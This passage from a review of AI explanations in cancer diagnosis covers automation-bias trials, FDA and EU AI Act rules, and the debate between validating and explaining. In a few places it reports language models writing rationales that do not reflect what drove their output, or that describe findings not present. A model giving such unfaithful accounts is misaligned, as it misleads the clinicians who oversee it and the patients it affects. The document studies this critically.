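Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. An audit that checks only whether statements are grounded could pass such explanations. True statements that support a wrong diagnosis, like those of the invented model that mistook invasive tumors for DCIS, may mislead readers most.

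The participants did not notice that the written explanations were a problem. They ranked this format first of the four, and they thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both made the same predictions.

Expertise seems to protect somewhat against misleading explanations. In Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians assessed skin conditions with several kinds of AI explanation. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, explanations written by a language model misled lay people, while experienced physicians were more resilient. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, every kind of explanation improved lay people's average accuracy, largely because they deferred to the AI.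 In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Pathologists who are in training or working outside their usual specialty may be closer to the beginner.

### Training and warning signs

Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of language models does not by itself make them immune to errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

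Averaged over all six cases, the physicians who received the errors scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning and named the right diagnosis 18.3 points less often. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the losses on the other three were twice as large, about 28 and 37 points. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group saw the recommendations without supporting text, so the trial measures the harm of wrong advice but not whether the written reasons added to it.

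A warning about the particular case may work better than a general course. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians with AI training and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

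The warning came from outside the explanation, as it did when He and colleagues showed people automatic scores for explanations of images they couldn't see. The warning may work less well in practice, because other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves, such as confusing two tumors that look alike.

### Explanations that invite checking

The strongest result in favor of written reasons comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, and the others received GPT-4's output as a brief answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis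 with step-by-step reasons. The radiologists with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more than those with the brief answer.

Some of the second difference may be due to more accurate advice, since the step-by-step diagnoses were right for 16 of the 20 patients and the brief answers for 15. One extra right diagnosis could raise the accuracy of radiologists who follow the advice by up to 5 percentage points. The difference was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.081) after the team adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

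Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade report on the trial, adds that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists rely on the model more appropriately, while the lists made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. But the evidence about errors is thin, because the step-by-step advice was wrong for only four patients. With about 25 radiologists in the group, there were roughly 100 decisions about the same four cases.

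The team's hospital, LMU Klinikum (2026), says that step-by-step explanations can make the AI's assumptions visible. In the published example, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a cancer that had spread from the eye. Every patient finding in its explanation also appears in the written description of the case, so GPT-4 could have produced the explanation without the scans. The item headed "Pathological Confirmation" mentions that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue, but includes no result. This partly supports the hospital's view, because a careful reader can see that the argument is weak, whether or not GPT-4 relied on it.

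Explanations also helped in a study of breast imaging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the 2026 study, in which researchers secretly moved 30% of an AI's ratings up or down by one category. Radiologists using an explainable version of the AI were less likely to adopt a wrong rating shown before their own reading or switch to one shown afterward. But if the researchers changed only the ratings, the original explanations would have contradicted the altered ratings, whereas the explanation of a genuine error usually supports the error.

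An explanation can also give clinicians something to compare with the image. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tried this with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. The AI showed its diagnosis of a chest X-ray along with four other X-rays on which physicians had confirmed the same finding.

| What the physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
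|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples may have helped a little when the AI was right, but they made no difference when it was wrong. The X-rays the AI got wrong were hard for the physicians even without its advice, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Each physician saw only three X-rays in each format, and for the wrong diagnoses the 95% intervals extend about 15 points either way, so the study could have missed a sizable effect. The choice of examples may also have limited their value. Four X-rays of the finding the AI wrongly suggested can help a reader reject that finding, but they don't show what the correct one might be. A pathology version could show patches of DCIS next to patches of invasive carcinoma that resemble it, and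 point out the edge of the duct as the feature to compare.

Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of checking helps when wrong suggestions come with poor explanations. Participants who saw both text and heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than those without explanations, but only when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. In the cytology study, however, the expert rated only 30% of the rationales for wrong answers as poor or misleading.

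### Reading the slide first

Like the expert in the cytology study, a pathologist can reach a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer. This is particularly useful when the model misses a tumor, because an all-clear gives the pathologist no suspicious feature to check. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

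Hospitals don't need new software to have pathologists read each case before seeing the AI's output. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection*, a study of 130 consecutive cases at two Dutch hospitals in 2025, one of three specialists first assessed each biopsy without AI. But an unaided reading takes time, and a pathologist may still abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's output. The breast imaging researchers measured this kind of change and found that explanations reduced it, though it remained a concern.

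### The missing trial in pathology

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned pathologists to see a language model's cancer diagnosis with or without its written reasons. Such a trial would also need a group working without AI, to show whether wrong advice makes pathologists less accurate than they would be alone. It should use the model's own errors, including confusions between look-alike tumors, because planted errors may be easier to spot.

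The study would also have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 50% to 35% in the opening example, each group would need about 170 readings of wrong diagnoses. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, that means about 850 readings per group, and more because each pathologist would read many slides. The researchers could include extra errors to save time, but pathologists who see a model fail repeatedly may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

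## What US and EU rules ask of an explanation

Explanations of medical software already have legal consequences. In the United States, some decision-support programs are not regulated as medical devices if clinicians can review the basis of their advice. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make the output interpretable. Neither rule explicitly requires developers to test whether a written explanation reflects what caused the model's output.

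### The four US criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including diagnostic software. In 2016 Congress excluded software for clinicians from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, gives the agency's current interpretation of those criteria. It makes a minor correction to the January 6 revision, which replaced the 2022 guidance. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics accused the agency of adding conditions in the 2022 version that aren't in the statute. The criterion about images, however, is in the statute.

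| Criterion | The software must | A model that diagnoses an H&E image and writes a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Fails |
| 2 | Display, analyze or print medical information, such as patient records or guidelines | Fails in the FDA's comparable examples |
| 3 | Support or provide recommendations to a health care professional | Fails if it gives one specific diagnosis, but can pass with a ranked list |
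| 4 | Enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on it | Depends on the rationale and the other information supplied |

Software has to meet all four criteria to avoid being classified as a device, so software that analyzes medical images is a device even if it explains its advice well. The FDA explicitly counts pathology images as medical images. One of its examples is a program that uses an abnormality's size, shape and appearance in an image to rank possible diagnoses. The agency classifies it as a device because it fails Criteria 1 and 2. Under the guidance's rule for reading the examples, it meets the other two, so it is a device even though a clinician can review the basis of its advice. Another example is a program that counts cells on digital slides and reviews their shape to find patients with low white blood cell counts.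 Its task resembles the one in the cytology study, and it fails the first three criteria.

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets all the other criteria. A model that reads slides doesn't meet them all, so this allowance doesn't cover it.

The allowance covers a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary for a radiology or pathology report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalize. A program that also analyzes the image to produce the findings is a device. RECAP-PATH first describes an image and then diagnoses it, and it analyzes the image in both steps. A version in which a pathologist wrote the description and the model saw only the text might qualify for the allowance,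 but it would still have to draw on sources that someone could verify. That is difficult for a language model that learned its criteria from an enormous amount of text.

For pathology, a line based on the type of input is somewhat arbitrary. A pathologist who reads that tumor cells have entered the stroma can check the slide. A family doctor may have a much harder time checking a risk estimate based on dozens of laboratory values, yet the program that produced it could be exempt. But the line does ensure that a persuasive explanation can't exempt image software from FDA review.

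### What independent review involves

The FDA recommends that developers meet Criterion 4 by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or corrupted inputs, which a model fails to do when it describes a slide that never uploaded. The agency doesn't accept independent review as a safeguard for urgent decisions, because people under time pressure rely more on automated advice. In the tumor-cell experiment, pathologists likewise gave the AI's estimates more weight under a countdown.

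One example in the guidance comes close to requiring causal faithfulness. A program reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. It fails Criterion 4 partly because it gives the clinician no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". However, the guidance doesn't describe how to test whether the variables a program lists are the ones that influenced its recommendations. If the software matches patients to a guideline, a programmer can check this by reading the code. But a language model could list variables that had no influence, and a clinician could carefully review those instead.

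### No authorized pathology product that writes reasons

No pathology product that writes free-text rationales appears to have FDA authorization. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. That statement might not cover a system like GleasonXAI, which takes its wording from a fixed list.

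Modella AI announced that the FDA had granted breakthrough designation to PathChat DX, its commercial extension of PathChat. This status gives a developer earlier and closer contact with the agency, but it is not permission to sell the product. Software that drafts radiology reports received the same designation in late November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

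Authorized AI for tissue slides is still uncommon. Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts 51 AI devices authorized in pathology-related categories by April 2026, of which only seven analyze whole-slide images. RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database* describes how Paige Prostate, the first authorized AI tool for detecting prostate cancer in biopsies, marks the area most likely to contain cancer so that a pathologist can look again. The pathologist can check that area without a written explanation.

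FDA's August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it isn't guidance and proposes no change of policy. It drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The paper suggests assessing generative AI somewhat as medicine assesses physicians, through exams and supervision. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes benchmark tests and clinical confirmation before a product is sold, followed by monitoring. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward.

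An exam for pathology models would need a text-only control, because Gemini-3-Pro answered more than half of the public pathology questions correctly without any images. An exam that scored only the diagnoses would also leave the rationales untested.

### Transparency and oversight in the EU

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, such as the hospitals that use it. For high-risk systems, the current requirement on the European Commission's *Article 13* page is that deployers must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions stating the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider who knows that handwriting on a slide can change the diagnosis should therefore have to disclose this.

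The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A classifier that writes no reasons could probably comply if the laboratory knew how to interpret its scores. A provider who includes rationales may have more to prove, because the instructions must be correct. If the instructions present the rationale as the actual basis of the diagnosis and nobody has tested this, the laboratory could argue that the instructions are misleading. This is one reading of the article, and no court has ruled on it yet.

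According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. A written rationale could help them interpret the output. But the article also requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and a persuasive rationale for a wrong diagnosis could make that harder.

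In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the Act's unusual attempt to write a psychological concept into law and question whether awareness of the bias is enough. The trial of physicians trained in AI gives some reason for doubt, because the doctors who received erroneous recommendations did much worse despite a 20-hour course. A provider could meet a duty to inform people about the bias without reducing it much.

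### How the rules reach cancer software

Software that diagnoses cancer from a tissue sample is an in vitro diagnostic, a device for examining specimens taken from the body. The EU regulates these devices separately and puts those that diagnose cancer in class C, the second highest of four risk classes. An independent body must assess a class C device before it is sold. The manufacturer must show that what the device measures is linked to the disease, that the device measures it correctly, and that the results are clinically accurate in the intended patients. All three requirements concern performance, and a device could meet them without giving reasons for its results.

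The independent assessment also brings the device under the AI Act's high-risk rules. EU institutions discussed loosening this link in 2026. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to change how the act applies to medical devices. But lawmakers agreed on May 7, 2026 to keep medical devices and in vitro diagnostics under the high-risk rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

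MDCG (2025), guidance from a group of national authorities, classifies AI diagnostics in classes B, C and D as high-risk but excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use. This exception could matter for language models because they are easy to adapt. A hospital that ran an open model with its own optimized prompt might have to meet only the conditions for in-house diagnostics, not Articles 13 and 14.

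The high-risk rules don't apply to commercial products yet either. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply to AI in regulated products, including diagnostics, from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, from December 2, 2027. The details could still change, because the amendment lets the Commission limit the act's requirements where sector-specific law has equivalent ones, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

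The act also contains a right to an explanation, but it doesn't normally cover a patient whose pathologist used AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only to the high-risk systems in Annex III, the list of stand-alone uses. Medical devices are high-risk under Annex I. The two annexes can overlap because Annex III includes emergency triage, and RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that a triage system may also be a medical device. This overlap doesn't extend to diagnosing a biopsy, which isn't emergency triage.

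Even where Article 86 applies, the explanation comes from the deployer. It has to cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital might well meet this requirement by telling a patient that an AI had suggested invasive carcinoma and a pathologist had confirmed invasion on the slide. The hospital wouldn't have to know why the model made the suggestion.

### The argument for relying on validation

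Some scholars think that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, verifying a system's results can matter more than explaining them. The philosopher Alex John London argues this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding its mechanism. Meanwhile, treatments with convincing theories behind them have turned out to be useless or harmful.

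In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) criticized explanations produced afterward for opaque models. They distinguished these models from interpretable ones, whose workings a person can follow. The explanation for an opaque model often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's outputs. The second model can match those outputs fairly well without giving the reasons for them, and its explanation may be unreliable for the patient in question. They wanted regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where appropriate, and not to require such explanations.

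In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also argued that people reading an explanation tend to assume the model saw what they would have looked for. A heatmap on a chest X-ray, for example, may highlight part of a lung, but it doesn't show what the model found there. The three authors accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases, but doubt that current methods can justify a decision about one patient. They recommend thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals.

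By this standard, US law treats pathology models sensibly, because a model that reads slides needs FDA review however good its explanations are. The exemption for other software is harder to defend, because a developer can avoid review by providing an explanation. Criterion 4 reduces this problem a little, because the FDA also expects clinicians to see the validation results.

### Contesting one diagnosis and finding new failures

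A validated accuracy is an average, and a pathologist has to decide about one patient. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a pathologist 85% of the time when choosing between DCIS and invasive carcinoma, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 22% of cases. In those disputes, the model is right with probability

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.15}{0.90 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.85} \approx 0.61.$$

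Always deferring to the model would give the wrong answer in 39% of the disputes, and the two accuracy figures can't show which ones. Validation on narrower groups, such as high-grade tumors with necrosis, would improve the odds of settling a dispute correctly, but the pathologist would still need information specific to this slide to contest the diagnosis.

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics*, argue that patients who want to contest a diagnosis need information about the system's data, possible biases, and performance, and about how it shares the work with doctors. Much of this is validation evidence, so a right to contest a diagnosis doesn't necessarily favor explanation over validation.

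Validation can also miss failures that are rare or new. If a staining fault causes a model to make errors and affects one slide in 2,000, a random validation set of 1,000 slides has a 61% chance of containing no affected slides. The set also can't contain faults from a scanner that the hospital buys next year.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on hospital records that learned that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Testing the model on past patients would have confirmed the pattern, but using it to decide whom to send home could have been deadly. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. A supporter of validation can fairly reply that the test measured the wrong thing and that a trial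 of the actual decisions would have revealed the danger, though such a trial would also have put patients at risk.

Something similar could happen in pathology when criteria change. A model that treats a missing myoepithelial layer as proof of invasion could still score well against labels made under the old criteria. If its rationales stated that rule, a pathologist could spot the problem immediately.

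### From heatmaps to written reasons

Most of these arguments predate models that write fluent medical rationales. London's argument is the least affected by such models because it doesn't depend on the form an explanation takes. The comparison with drugs is limited, though, because a model's rationale can change the pathologist's decision, while a leaflet's account of how aspirin works doesn't change how the drug works. Validating only the model's diagnoses would therefore miss part of the product's effect.

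The objection from Babic and colleagues applies directly to SlideSeek, where a separate agent explains the diagnosis PathChat+ made. It applies less well to RECAP-PATH, which uses its description as an input to the diagnosis. An edit test could show how much the description affects the result. HERMES is closer to the interpretable models Babic and colleagues prefer, at least in its last step, where it calculates the answer from the numbers in its rationale.

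Written reasons name the finding, which largely closes the gap that Ghassemi and colleagues found in heatmaps. But while a heatmap may highlight the wrong cells, a written reason can also report mitoses that aren't there. Readers may come up with a convincing interpretation of a heatmap themselves, whereas a language model gives them one. In the chest X-ray experiment, when the AI was wrong, readers were less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap.

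Written rationales are more useful than heatmaps for contesting a single diagnosis, and they don't always have to be causally faithful to serve this purpose. The pathologist needs to be able to check the disputed finding and use it to distinguish the model's diagnosis from the alternative. A false report of tumor cells in the stroma is a good reason to reject invasive carcinoma, but the diagnosis may still be right if the error is in the nuclear grade.

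Finding new failures is harder without causal faithfulness. Caruana and colleagues could read a rule that their model used, but a written rationale may not describe what the model used, as the tests with planted hints showed. A developer who reads thousands of rationales may still notice an outdated criterion or unusually frequent references to stain color. But the lack of any mention of the request form is poor evidence that the form had no influence.

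The written rationale is part of the product, so a developer can validate them together and doesn't have to choose between validation and explanation. If pathologists did better without the rationale, the provider could probably remove it and still comply with Article 13, as long as laboratories could interpret the diagnoses correctly.
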